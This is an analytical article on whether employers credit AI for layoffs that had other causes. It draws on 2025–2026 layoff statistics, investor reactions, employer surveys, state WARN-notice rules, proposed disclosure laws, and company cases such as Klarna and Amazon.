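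Job postings for software developers on Indeed peaked in the first half of 2022, soon after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, and had been falling for months when ChatGPT was released. A study by researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution found that the kinds of jobs people do also began changing faster before ChatGPT's release, in 2021. In information, finance, and professional and business services, the changes after the release differed little from those of 2021 and early 2022, according to Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI*.

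The decline in software hiring began too early for ChatGPT to have started it, but AI could still be a reason it continued. A company might have stopped hiring in 2022 because borrowing had become expensive, then decided not to start again in 2025 because its existing programmers were getting more done with AI.

Over-hiring also becomes a weaker explanation each year. A company that hired too many people in 2021 can correct the mistake in a round or two of layoffs, so these cuts should tail off. But job cuts in the technology industry rose again, from 133,988 in 2024 to 154,445 in 2025. Andy Challenger attributed the rise to the industry moving into AI faster than any other and to "over-hiring over the last decade". A decade of over-hiring would help explain why the correction was taking so long, but that claim is much broader than one about pandemic hiring and harder to test.

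Challenger's figures contain one hint that companies may have relabelled some of their usual layoffs as AI layoffs. CBS News put the AI-attributed cuts in tech at about 51,000 in 2025, which leaves roughly 103,000 that tech companies attributed to other causes. In 2024 that remainder was at least 121,000, even if every AI-attributed cut in the country was in tech. Tech companies' cuts for other reasons therefore fell by some 18,000 or more while their AI-attributed cuts rose sharply. Relabelling would produce this pattern, but so would a real rise in AI layoffs as the usual layoffs declined.

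### Layoffs stayed low in 2026 while AI got more of the blame

2026 provided a further test because the economy grew faster and employers cited AI much more often. GDP grew at annual rates of 2.5%, 2.2% and 4.3% in the first three quarters, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown reported that underlying private demand grew at 5.8% in the third quarter.

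Layoffs stayed low throughout. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, or 1% of payroll employees, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026). New claims for unemployment insurance were 200,000 in the first week of November, down from 228,000 in the same week of 2025, and their four-week average of 195,000 was the lowest on record. Weekly claims had fallen to 189,000 in July, the lowest since 1969. Hiring remained slow, at 3.4% of payrolls in September. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

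Almost a year after the brief, there was still no wave of layoffs, which supports its main claim. However, Goldman Sachs expects large AI job losses in the next recession.

However, the low layoff rate can't show whether employers were honest about AI. Raising the national rate by a tenth of a percentage point would take about 160,000 extra layoffs a month, twelve times the monthly average that employers attributed to AI in 2026. Even if AI had really replaced every one of those workers, the rate would still have rounded to 1%.

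The boom of 2026 is harder to reconcile with the brief's account. If companies had been using AI to hide weak sales, they should have had less to hide as demand picked up, but they blamed AI for far more cuts than in 2025. The quarterly pattern gives the weak-demand account a little support, since companies blamed AI for many cuts in the spring, when growth was modest, and for few in August and September, when the economy was growing fast. But the number rose again in November.

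Weak demand is a poor general explanation for the cuts of 2026, although individual companies can lose customers even during a boom, and some of them may have blamed AI. If many of the cuts were blamed on AI but had other causes, the more likely causes are hiring mistakes made at least four years earlier, or a wish for higher profits at companies that were already doing well.

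## Why a company would credit AI for layoffs, and whether investors reward it

Oxford Economics suspected that some companies blame AI for unrelated layoffs because doing so "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or past over-hiring, according to the brief as quoted by Lichtenberg. This suspicion is an inference from companies' incentives, and none of the press accounts describes a check of individual companies, such as comparing what a firm said about AI with the software it had installed.

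On average, investors don't seem to have rewarded AI-related layoffs. This only partly weakens the brief's argument, because a company has a motive to blame AI whenever its managers expect the real reason to be received worse.

### What investors learn from each explanation

If an insurer doubled its claims department in 2021 and now wants to dismiss forty clerks, it saves the same wages whatever reason it gives. But the reason can affect its share price by changing the profits investors expect in future years.

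If the insurer admits that it is losing customers, investors will expect lower income, only partly offset by the saved wages. If it admits to over-hiring, they learn that its managers paid idle staff for years and may misjudge again. If it credits AI, investors may conclude that it can serve the same customers with fewer people and that other departments will soon make similar savings.

Investors can see the sales, debts and staff numbers that the insurer publishes, but not how many claims its software settles or how many clerks it would have kept without the software. It is therefore easier for a company to hide over-hiring with a false AI story than to hide weak demand. Falling sales will show up in the next quarterly results, but the accounts don't show how many people the company should not have hired.

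Economists analyse this kind of problem with signalling theory, which Michael Spence set out in 1973. A signal is something a company does or says that outsiders use to judge a quality they can't observe. It is informative only if companies that lack the quality find it harder to send the signal. In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, a study of Chinese companies that exaggerate their use of AI, Wen and Guo (2026) argue that AI claims fail this test because outsiders can hardly judge a company's algorithms, data and technical staff, and exaggerating costs far less than real research. Weak companies can therefore make the same claims as strong ones.

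A company takes less risk by exaggerating what AI will do than by exaggerating what it already does. If the insurer says its software already settles 60% of claims, its own staff can contradict it, and shareholders may sue over a false statement of fact. If it says it expects AI to take over the work, nobody can prove it wrong for a year or two. Jason Schloetzer, a business professor at Georgetown University, told Quartz that AI gives executives "a reason that's difficult to disprove". He would prefer companies to break down their job cuts by cause, for example by attributing 150 of 500 to the automation of particular office tasks and 350 to market conditions and a change of strategy. Outsiders could check a statement like that more easily, which would also make it more believable.

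A made-up example shows how the choice might look to the insurer's managers. Suppose the company is worth $10 billion, and they expect its shares to fall by 5% if they admit to over-hiring but by only 2% if they credit AI. Crediting AI protects 3% of the company's value, or $300 million. If they see a one-in-ten chance of being found out, the false explanation pays unless exposure would cost more than:

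$300 million ÷ 0.1 = $3 billion

The shares fall in both cases, and the managers still have a reason to blame AI.

A company might want to hide problems besides over-hiring and weak sales. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, suggested to Allwork.Space (2026) that some companies blame AI to avoid telling investors that they have struggled with tariffs, lower immigration and uncertain government policy.

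### Cappelli's phantom layoffs

Peter Cappelli, the Wharton professor, described an earlier version of the same behaviour to Lichtenberg. Share prices used to rise on news of job cuts, and research he had seen showed that some companies took advantage by announcing "phantom layoffs", which they never carried out. Prices stopped rising on such news "a few decades ago", when investors began to notice. Cappelli believes companies now credit AI because "that's what they think investors want to hear".

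The comparison with phantom layoffs is useful but not exact. Anyone can check whether a company carried out an announced layoff by counting its staff a year later, but its reason for dismissing people is much harder to check. If investors took a while to notice phantom layoffs, they could take longer to notice false reasons for real ones.

Cappelli's account also implies that misleading investors brings a smaller reward as more companies try it. There are signs that this has begun with AI. Ally Warson, a partner at the investment firm UP.Partners, told CNBC that companies explain layoffs with whatever is in the media, according to Market Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, a policy brief from Stanford University, notes that industry leaders and labour economists are sceptical of companies that attribute layoffs to AI.

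### Reasons to keep quiet about AI

A company's staff, customers and critics hear the same announcement as its investors. The share of employees worried about losing their jobs to AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 40% in 2026, according to figures from the consultancy Mercer, reported by Quartz. Wei Cai, who teaches accounting at Columbia Business School, links generative AI to employees worrying more about job security and to worse ratings for their chief executives.

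Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks this fear costs companies money. He and his colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on the jobs site Glassdoor and found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole. He explained in the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions* that employees fear losing their jobs once they have helped their company adopt AI. Companies whose employees felt worse about AI also had lower productivity, while managers' optimism about AI had no clear relation to productivity. Ma concludes that the fear lowers productivity, but low productivity could also cause the fear, since people at a struggling company have more reason to worry about any new technology.

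Public attention also deters companies from crediting AI for layoffs. A large employer that says software is replacing its people may face angry customers, questions from politicians and, as Montefiore had reason to fear, demands from a union.

Executives could have reasons to blame AI for layoffs even if they don't care about the share price. According to Fortune (2026), some do it partly because they expect it to push the remaining employees to adopt the technology. Hans De Witte, a work psychologist at KU Leuven in Belgium, calls the belief that frightened people work harder "dangerous", because job insecurity reduces productivity and creativity. Schloetzer adds that executives find it psychologically easier to blame technological change than their own incompetence.

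These incentives vary by employer. A publicly traded technology company has shareholders who care about AI, and if it sells AI products, crediting them for a layoff also advertises them. A non-profit hospital has no shareholders and may have to deal with a union. This difference could explain why nearly all the AI-attributed cuts of 2025 were in technology, but the reason may simply be that technology companies were the first to use AI heavily.

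The incentives can also change quickly. Once a few well-known companies have blamed AI and survived the criticism, the next company has less to fear, which may partly explain the jump in AI-attributed cuts in the second half of 2025. By the end of the year, having fewer employees was becoming "a badge of honor" among the chief executives of the largest US companies, according to Geoff Colvin of Fortune, quoted in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025).

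### How to measure investors' reaction

A share price moves for many reasons, so a rise or fall after a layoff doesn't by itself reveal what investors thought of it. Researchers use a method called an event study to separate the news from movements in the wider market. They calculate the share's abnormal return, which is its actual return minus the return they would have expected without the news. The expected return comes from the share's past behaviour. If it has usually moved by 1.2% when the market moved by 1%, then (leaving out a small allowance for the share's own long-run trend):

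expected return = 1.2 × market return

Suppose that in the three days around the insurer's announcement the market rises by 2% and the insurer's shares rise by 0.4%. The expected return is 1.2 × 2% = 2.4%, so the abnormal return is:

0.4% − 2.4% = −2.0%

A newspaper could truthfully report that the shares rose after the layoffs, even though an event study, which adjusts for the wider market's movement, would show that investors lowered their valuation of the company by 2%, or $200 million for a company worth $10 billion.

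Researchers usually measure the share-price reaction over a short period, so that other news has less time to interfere. For example, *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper on how AI news affects share prices, adds up abnormal returns from the day before an event to the day after, with the day before included to catch leaks. Around one event in February 2026, the paper found the sharpest falls among companies whose income was most directly threatened by faster modernisation with AI. Such a company's shares might fall for months whether or not it had laid anyone off, which is a reason for caution about longer periods.

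One company's share-price change means little, because many shares move by several percentage points over three days for no obvious reason. If a typical share moves by 4 points, the average for 23 companies will still move by about 4 ÷ √23 = 0.8 points. Even a large study can mislead if companies announce layoffs with their quarterly results, because investors react to both at once.

A harder problem is that an event study compares the share price after the announcement with what it would have been if the company had announced nothing, while the brief compares the AI explanation with a less flattering one for the same layoffs. If the insurer's shares fall by 2% after it credits AI, we still don't know whether they would have fallen by 5% if it had admitted to over-hiring. Researchers can compare companies that gave different reasons, but those companies probably differ in other ways too.

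### What happened to share prices

Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, published the most relevant analysis about three weeks before the brief. Clifford explains that shares used to tend to rise when a company described its layoffs as a strategic restructuring, and to fall when it blamed lower sales or higher costs. Goldman's analysts found that the recent increase in layoff announcements had come mainly from companies that gave harmless-sounding reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation, but their shares still fell by an average of 2%. HR Grapevine's *Companies who cut jobs for 'efficiency' underperforming market rivals, Goldman finds* (2025) describes the 2% as a shortfall against the broader market.

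The old pattern fits the brief's argument, since a better explanation for layoffs led to a better share price. Clifford and Cappelli disagree about this history, because Cappelli thinks investors stopped rewarding layoff announcements decades ago. Goldman's result suggests that a better explanation no longer helped the share price by late 2025. But Goldman's group included companies that cited automation and other new technology, so the 2% doesn't measure the effect of AI-attributed layoffs alone.

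Goldman's analysts thought investors didn't believe the companies. Those that had announced layoffs had faster growth in investment spending, debt and interest costs than others in the same industry, and slower profit growth. The analysts inferred that the companies might really have made the cuts to offset rising interest costs and falling profitability.

That would mean many of the cuts were relabelled as AI layoffs, but the same accounts would also fit a company moving money from staff to AI investment. A company that borrows heavily to build data centres will have rising investment, debt and interest costs, and may cut jobs to help pay for them.

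Ma's team studied hundreds of AI-related investments and layoffs that US public companies announced over five years. He describes the results in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). The average stock return after layoff announcements was close to zero, and the reaction was negative or near zero in more than half of cases. A few companies did much better, including the payments company Block, whose shares jumped. Ma also found that some companies had laid people off before investing in AI, to free up money for it.

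Ma takes the weak reaction as a sign that AI layoffs have hidden drawbacks, especially for morale. That is possible, but a return near zero could have other causes. Investors might already have expected the layoffs, or they might have welcomed the lower wage bill but worried equally about why the company needed it.

Investors might also have good reason to ignore these announcements. The research firm Gartner found that companies with high returns on AI cut their workforces at nearly the same rate as companies with low or negative returns, according to Fortune (2026). If so, investors can learn almost nothing from a layoff about whether a company's AI works. Suppose 30 of 100 companies earn high returns from AI, and half of each group cuts jobs. Then 15 of the 50 companies that cut jobs have high returns, which is the same 30% as among all 100 companies.

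Even real savings from AI might not raise share prices. Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School told CNBC that if every company in an industry uses AI to cut costs, none gains an advantage. Competing insurers, for instance, might have to pass the savings on to customers through lower premiums.

### CNBC's count of 23 companies

The most widely repeated figures come from the business channel CNBC, which followed 23 large US companies in the S&P 500 that had tied layoffs to AI. According to Market Briefs, 13 of them were trading below their announcement-day price by 15 May 2026, and those 13 had fallen by an average of about 25%. The Taiwanese site TechNews called AI cost-cutting "box-office poison" in the headline of *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥* (2026) and said investors had long since stopped believing the story.

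CNBC's figures are too weak to support that. Thirteen out of 23 is close to half, and anyone tossing 23 coins would get at least 13 heads about a third of the time. The 25% is an average of the losers only. If the other ten companies had gained an average of 32.5%, the average for all 23 would be zero:

(13 × −25%) + (10 × 32.5%) = 0

The companies' shares also had different amounts of time to rise or fall. Salesforce announced its cuts in September 2025 and Nike in January 2026, so the count covers about eight months for Salesforce and four for Nike. Other events could have affected the companies in that time, and Market Briefs mentions tariffs and the higher costs that followed the war in Iran.

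The count also did not subtract the overall market's movement. Doing so might make the 23 companies look worse, because enthusiasm for AI had pushed the market to record highs. But a fair comparison would also have to account for each company's industry, since investors could have sold a software company's shares because they feared competition from AI.

The list of companies is also doubtful. Nike cited "automation" at its distribution centres, which may not mean AI. Market Briefs also includes a 54% fall at Fiverr, a small Israeli company that isn't in the S&P 500. CNBC's count is decent evidence that blaming AI doesn't guarantee a lasting rise in the share price, but it doesn't show much more than that.

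### Whether the reward has to be real

Executives who blame AI to please investors may be wrong about what investors want. They act before they see the reaction, and they are more likely to remember a stock jump like Block's than an average reaction near zero. Cappelli's explanation requires only that companies believe investors will approve, since he refers to what companies "think" investors want to hear.

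There is some evidence that investors can temporarily reward companies for talking about AI. According to Wen and Guo's summary, an earlier study of US companies by Li found that those that talked more about AI had higher abnormal returns around their earnings reports, but only those that had really invested in AI did better than expected over the next 180 trading days. Wen and Guo found that in China, the shares of companies that exaggerated most did better than expected for three to six months and worse over the following six. Neither result is about layoffs, but a temporary gain might be enough for managers whose pay depends on this year's share price.

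Wen and Guo also found a wider gap between talk and investment at companies that had trouble raising money. This fits Goldman's finding that companies announcing layoffs had rising debts and interest costs. Such companies would have the most reason to want a more flattering explanation for their layoffs.

If executives wrongly believed that investors reward layoffs credited to AI, that belief should fade as they see the results. Yet employers attributed far more cuts to AI in 2026 than in 2025, even though Goldman's analysis was public by mid-December 2025. Executives may still have expected the truth to hurt them more, or they may have been slow to learn. They may have cared more about protecting their reputations or getting staff to use AI. It's also possible that more of them were telling the truth. The investor motive alone doesn't explain the increase well, because the reward seems to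 have been small before the increase began.

Honest companies also have a motive to credit AI for layoffs. An insurer whose software really does settle claims has at least as much reason to tell investors that AI caused its layoffs as one that hired too many clerks. Oxford Economics was right that investors should treat these announcements with suspicion, but the incentive alone is not evidence of how many are false.

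## What employers report in surveys and legal notices

Oxford Economics distrusted companies' public claims that AI caused their layoffs, because the companies had investors to please. Employers have less reason to impress shareholders when they explain their staffing to central banks, pollsters and state labour departments. In surveys run by central banks, about nine in ten executives report that AI has had no effect on how many people they employ. In New York, no employer appears to have named AI on a legally required layoff notice. Commercial polls give far higher figures for AI's effect on employment.

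The central-bank surveys support the brief's claim that AI has replaced few workers. They offer less support for its suggestion that companies exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, because the effect executives report to central banks is small but no smaller than the one employers have announced in public.

### What executives tell central banks

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how AI had changed employment at the executive's own firm over the past three years, with five answers ranging from a rise of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%. To calculate averages, they counted changes of more than 5% as 7.5% and smaller changes as 2.5%.

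| Country | Executives reporting no effect | Average effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 89% | −0.09% |
| United Kingdom | 89% | −0.14% |
| Germany | 95% | +0.07% |
| Australia | 81% | +0.32% |

The British figures come from the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, a monthly survey with about 2,500 replies, and the American ones from a similar panel of about 1,000 at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta.

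The American average looks like nothing, but the country has about 160 million payroll jobs:

160 million × 0.09% = 144,000

That is twice the 71,825 cuts that employers publicly attributed to AI from 2023 to 2025. The comparison is rough because the survey covers only businesses, while the 160 million includes government workers. The survey result also counts a firm that lost 0.5% of its staff to AI as having lost 2.5%, and it includes vacancies left unfilled, which Challenger's tally misses. Still, the effect that executives reported to a central bank is not much smaller than the public count implies, as one might expect it to be if companies had invented most of their AI layoffs for investors.

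These answers deserve to be taken seriously. The organisers of the American and British panels check members' identities and don't pay them to take part. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of the respondents in paid online surveys of narrow groups were impostors. Executives on the two panels have also been good at predicting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead.

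However, the question covers only the net effect on employment, so an insurer that dismissed forty clerks because of AI and hired forty engineers to run the software could truthfully report no change.

The same executives expect more to happen in the next three years. Of the firms in all four countries, 63% expect no effect on employment, 18% a small fall and 8% a large one, which leaves 11% expecting a rise. If all those rises were small, the average would be:

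(18% × −2.5%) + (8% × −7.5%) + (11% × 2.5%) = −0.8%

The published average is an expected 0.7% fall in employment, or about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. More than half of the expected losses come from the 8% of firms that foresee large cuts, so the forecast depends heavily on this small group and on the 7.5% cut the researchers assigned to it. Early in 2025, British executives expected AI to lower employment by 0.8% over three years, and by the following winter they expected 1.4%.

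In January 2026 the Bank of England asked some of the British firms that expected AI to reduce their employment how this would happen. The firms attributed about two-thirds of the expected reduction to hiring fewer people and the rest to more people leaving. If they are right, a count of layoffs will miss most of AI's effect on jobs, even if firms are honest about why they lay people off.

### The New York Fed's survey

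Each August, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys firms in New York and northern New Jersey and asks those that use AI whether they have laid off workers because of it in the past six months. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that 4% of service firms using AI said they had, while no manufacturers did. Among those service firms, 15% had hired fewer people because of AI, 13% had hired more, and just over a third had retrained staff.

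The 4% is up from 1% in August 2025, while the share of service firms using AI rose from 40% to 61%. The share of all service firms reporting AI layoffs therefore rose from about 0.4% to 2.4%. The six months before August 2026 include the spring and early summer, when AI was the reason employers most often gave publicly for layoffs. The survey suggests that some of the increase in layoffs publicly attributed to AI was real, since these firms had no investors to impress by answering. But the figure has varied widely, from 10% in 2024 to 1% in 2025, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025), and neither post gives the number of firms that replied.

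Firms' forecasts of their own layoffs have been poor, or at least hard to confirm. In August 2025, 13% of service firms expected to lay people off because of AI within six months, about the same share as a year earlier. The bank contrasts the earlier forecast with the 1% that reported such layoffs in 2025. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the August 2024 forecast covered the months to February, while the August 2025 question about actual layoffs covered the months after that. Neither survey would have counted layoffs made in November 2024.

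Official statistics from Britain and the United States are similar. Egan reported in *Generative AI*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, that 23% of firms in Britain's Business Insights and Conditions Survey used AI and 4% of those had cut staff because of it, or about one British firm in a hundred. In US Census data cited by SIEPR, 5% of firms reported any effect on employment, with as many gains as losses.

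### The Harvard Business Review survey

Davenport and Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide in December 2025 for the Harvard Business Review, separating job cuts made because AI was already in use from those made in anticipation of it. In anticipation of AI, 39% of organisations had made low to moderate cuts and 21% had made large ones, while another 29% were hiring fewer people, according to The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*. Only 2% had made large cuts tied to AI they had put in place, the consumer site Cheapism reported.

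Large anticipatory cuts therefore outnumbered large cuts based on working AI by about ten to one. Companies that make anticipatory cuts can honestly blame AI for them, but an executive who wanted to cut staff anyway could give the same answer, and a survey couldn't distinguish the two.

The 60% share of organisations that made anticipatory cuts can't be typical of employers in general. In the Atlanta Fed's panel, only 11% of American executives reported that AI had affected employment in either direction. If the 21% share with large cuts held across the US and each of those employers cut a tenth of its staff, the cuts would total 2.1% of 160 million jobs, or about 3.4 million. That is nearly three times the increase in American layoffs in 2025.

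Part of the gap may come from the kinds of firms surveyed, since Yotzov and colleagues found that larger firms expect AI to reduce their staff by more. The surveys also asked different questions, so an executive who cut staff in anticipation of AI might tell a central bank that AI had had no effect so far, but report the cut to Davenport and Srinivasan. Even if 60% is much too high for the whole economy, the ten-to-one ratio may be informative, provided their survey overstated both kinds of cut to a similar degree.

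Other business polls report high figures. One-third of firms reported AI-driven layoffs in a survey of top executives covered by Allwork.Space's *1 in 3 Companies Have Already Cut Jobs Thanks to AI* (2026), although 53% planned to employ more people in 2026. Mercer found that 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to cause at least some staff reduction within two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*. Nearly every executive can agree with that statement because "at least some" could mean a single job at a company of 50,000.

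### Managers who stress AI because it sounds better

A Resume.org poll seems to confirm Oxford Economics' suspicion that firms use AI as cover for layoffs. Of 1,000 hiring managers asked about their plans for 2026, 59% said they emphasise AI when explaining hiring freezes or layoffs because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints, according to NJBIA's *Survey Finds 6 in 10 Companies Make AI the Scapegoat for Layoffs*.

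Resume.org, which ran the survey itself, is an online résumé-building service, according to Briefly's *Turmoil ahead for US job market as genAI disruption kicks up waves*. It benefits from publicity about a difficult job market, which is a reason to look closely at what the managers agreed to, though it doesn't make their answers false.

They agreed that they *emphasise* AI. A manager with two true reasons for a layoff, new software and a tight budget, may mention the software first, and that is presentation more than deception. In the same poll, 9% of managers said AI had fully replaced certain roles, 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires, and 45% reported little or no effect on staffing, according to Resume.org's *The Great Turnover*. The clearest cases of using AI as cover would be managers who stress AI and also report little or no effect. If all 1,000 managers answered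 both questions, the smallest possible overlap is:

59% + 45% − 100% = 4%

Between 4% and 45% of managers could be crediting AI for staffing decisions it barely affected. Even the lower figure would justify Oxford Economics' wording that "some firms" do this, but neither figure would justify NJBIA's headline that six in ten companies use AI as a scapegoat. The poll also combines hiring freezes with layoffs and counts managers, not jobs, so it can't be used to correct Challenger's total.

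Resume.org's figures also vary a good deal between polls. In February 2026 it surveyed nearly 1,000 US business leaders, and 21% said AI was the sole reason their companies had eliminated roles, according to TechIntelPro's *21% Firms Freeze Entry-Level Hiring Due to AI*. Another 19% called it the main reason and 26% a contributing one. These leaders answered a different question from the managers in the earlier poll, and the 21% could include cuts made in anticipation of AI's effects. Still, a total of two-thirds citing AI as at least part of the reason is hard to reconcile with the nine in ten executives who told central banks that it had not changed their headcount.

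### New York's layoff notices

New York State's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires large employers to give 90 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closing, with certain exceptions. In March 2025, on the orders of Governor Kathy Hochul, the state's labour department added a box to the WARN notice form for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology it has introduced, such as AI or robots (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*).

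No company had ticked the box by the end of January 2026, according to Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*, though more than 160 had filed notices by about then. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reported the same result in May. The most recent account, Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (3 December 2026), also reports no notices citing AI "in the year since" the change. It is unclear from that wording whether anyone has checked the notices filed since the spring, when companies across the country blamed AI most often.

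At first sight, the blank boxes look like proof that employers tell investors one thing and the state another. AI accounted for 4.5% of the cuts announced nationwide in 2025, and if 4.5% of 160 companies had ticked the box, there would be about seven ticks. But the 4.5% is a share of jobs, and a few very large announcements supplied most of them. If AI was behind only 1% of layoff plans, the chance that none of 160 companies would have a reason to tick the box is:

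0.99¹⁶⁰ = 20%

An empty record is therefore quite possible even if every company answered honestly.

Companies may also have left the box blank when AI did play a part. Lawyers disagree about whether companies have to answer. Gutstein and Uddin call the box mandatory, but National Law Review points out that legislators never changed the law, so employers may wonder whether it is optional. The form also doesn't define "automation," and employers may not know whether AI has to be the only cause. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clearer guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." Ticking the box can also damage a company's reputation, with no share-price gain to offset the damage.

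The follow-up question is also a problem because it asks which technology the employer has introduced. A company that cut jobs in the hope of future software, or to pay for data centres, has nothing to enter and could reasonably leave the box blank. So could a company that told investors a false story about AI but told the state the truth. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to compare each notice with the company's public statements about the same layoff and find out what software it was using.

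### Laws that would ask for more

States have begun to ask for more detail. California's SB 951 applies when AI or other automation replaces workers and causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). The employer's notice must then describe the job functions that the technology will take over, and the state must publish a summary every quarter. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026, and it left the notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. It takes effect in July 2027. Earlier drafts would also have required employers to report when they stopped hiring because of AI, which is how British executives expect most of the job losses to occur. Legislators removed that requirement.

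Connecticut has required layoff notices to address AI since October 2026, according to Giella. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many people AI had displaced and how many jobs they had left unfilled because of AI. Governor Hochul had not signed it by late August, when its sponsors publicly urged her to do so in New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). A separate proposal, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would add the AI question to the layoff-notice law itself.

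The main federal proposal is the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced on 5 November 2025. Listed companies and federal agencies would have 30 days after each quarter to report how many people they had laid off, hired or begun retraining because of AI, and how many posts they had decided not to refill. The Labor Department would publish the results and decide which private companies also had to report. The bill contains no penalty for a false or missing report.

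The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) is not law. Three House members introduced the House version on 18 June 2026, and PolicySoup reports that the Senate version has not left committee. In December, Giella still listed both versions as proposals. Unless Congress passes one of them before its term ends in early January 2027, both will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The bill would count layoffs "substantially due to the replacement or automation by artificial intelligence" of the work those people did. Of the four kinds of cut, this describes replacement. An insurer whose software now settles claims would have to report the clerks it dismissed as a result. It would not have to report clerks it cut to pay for a pricing system or because it had hired too many, since AI had not taken over their work. The bill is less clear about anticipatory cuts. If the insurer dismisses clerks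 because it expects the software to arrive next autumn, lawyers could disagree about whether AI is replacing their work yet. The Labor Department could settle this by asking about such cuts separately, since the bill lets it request other information about AI's effects on jobs.

As written, the bill could separate replacement from budget shifts and relabelled cuts, but it would group the last two together. Anticipatory cuts might fall into either group. Employers would also judge for themselves what "substantially" means.

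The bill's sponsors want the layoff numbers for nearly opposite reasons. Hawley says that AI "is already replacing American workers". Steven Horsford, who leads the House version, says that too many companies are "using it as cover to push workers out" (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026). The reports could help test both claims. For example, a company that told investors it made 4,000 layoffs because of AI, but reported only 200 to the Labor Department, would have to explain the difference.

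## Five companies that linked job cuts to AI

Klarna, Amazon, Salesforce, Block and Procter & Gamble are among the best-known employers to have linked job cuts to AI. They aren't a representative sample, because companies become well known in this debate by making very large cuts or very bold claims. Companies don't have to report the causes of their layoffs, so outsiders must judge each case by what the company announced and what it did next.

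| Company | Cut | Best fit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Work of 700 customer service agents, 2024 | Replacement, partly reversed | Low |
| Amazon | 14,000 jobs in October 2025, 16,000 in January 2026 | Relabelled cut, though Amazon dropped the label | Moderate |
| Salesforce | About 4,000 support posts, September 2025 | Replacement | Moderate |
| Block | Over 4,000 jobs, February 2026 | Anticipatory cut, with some over-hiring | Moderate |
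| Procter & Gamble | 20% to 30% of product-supply jobs by 2030 | Anticipatory cut | High that it is a forecast, low that AI is the main cause |

### Klarna

Klarna is a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments. Oxford Economics used it as an example of how slow and messy the move to AI can be, not of a company using AI as cover. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the brief cited the chief executive as saying Klarna planned to reverse some of 700 AI-linked job cuts because customer service had suffered.

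In February 2024, Klarna announced that its new AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. That figure was an estimate of work done, not a count of jobs lost.

Klarna also had reasons to cut costs regardless of what AI could do. It had dismissed about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and it needed to appeal to investors as it prepared to list its shares in New York.

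The reversal is evidence against over-hiring, because losing hundreds of unneeded agents should not have made the service worse. The best explanation is that software took over the simpler questions and Klarna overestimated how well the software would handle the rest. But simply cutting the support budget would also have made the service worse. The software kept most of the work if Klarna brought back only 70 agents, but the original claim was mostly wrong if it brought back 600.

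### Amazon

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, first cited AI as the reason for job cuts and then gave a less flattering explanation, the opposite of what the brief would suggest.

In June 2025, Jassy told staff in a memo that Amazon expected its corporate workforce to shrink "as we get efficiency gains from using AI". In October, the company announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts, which NewsNation linked to Amazon's growing investment in AI. Jassy then attributed the cuts to "culture" and to "a lot more layers" after years of rapid growth, Zillman reports. Amazon announced another 16,000 cuts in late January 2026.

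The June memo was a forecast, but readers could easily mistake it for the reason behind the October layoffs. In effect, Jassy later admitted that Amazon had hired too many people, or at least too many managers. Weak demand is an unlikely cause, since sales at Amazon's cloud computing division grew 24% in the last quarter of 2025.

Amazon's chief executive has since given another reason for the company's 14,000 job cuts, which could affect the national count of cuts attributed to AI. If Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted Amazon's cuts under AI, they made up 45% of the AI-attributed cuts in October 2025 and a quarter of those for the year.

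A budget shift is the main alternative. Amazon expected its capital spending to exceed $200 billion in 2026, up 60% from 2025, and Zillman describes it as looking for savings wherever it can while it builds data centres. Spending was therefore due to rise by about $75 billion. If each of the 30,000 corporate employees cost Amazon $200,000 a year, the layoffs would save:

30,000 × $200,000 = $6 billion

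That is 8% of the increase. Job cuts on this scale can't pay for the data centres, although they may reassure investors who dislike the spending. Amazon's shares initially fell after it gave the forecast.

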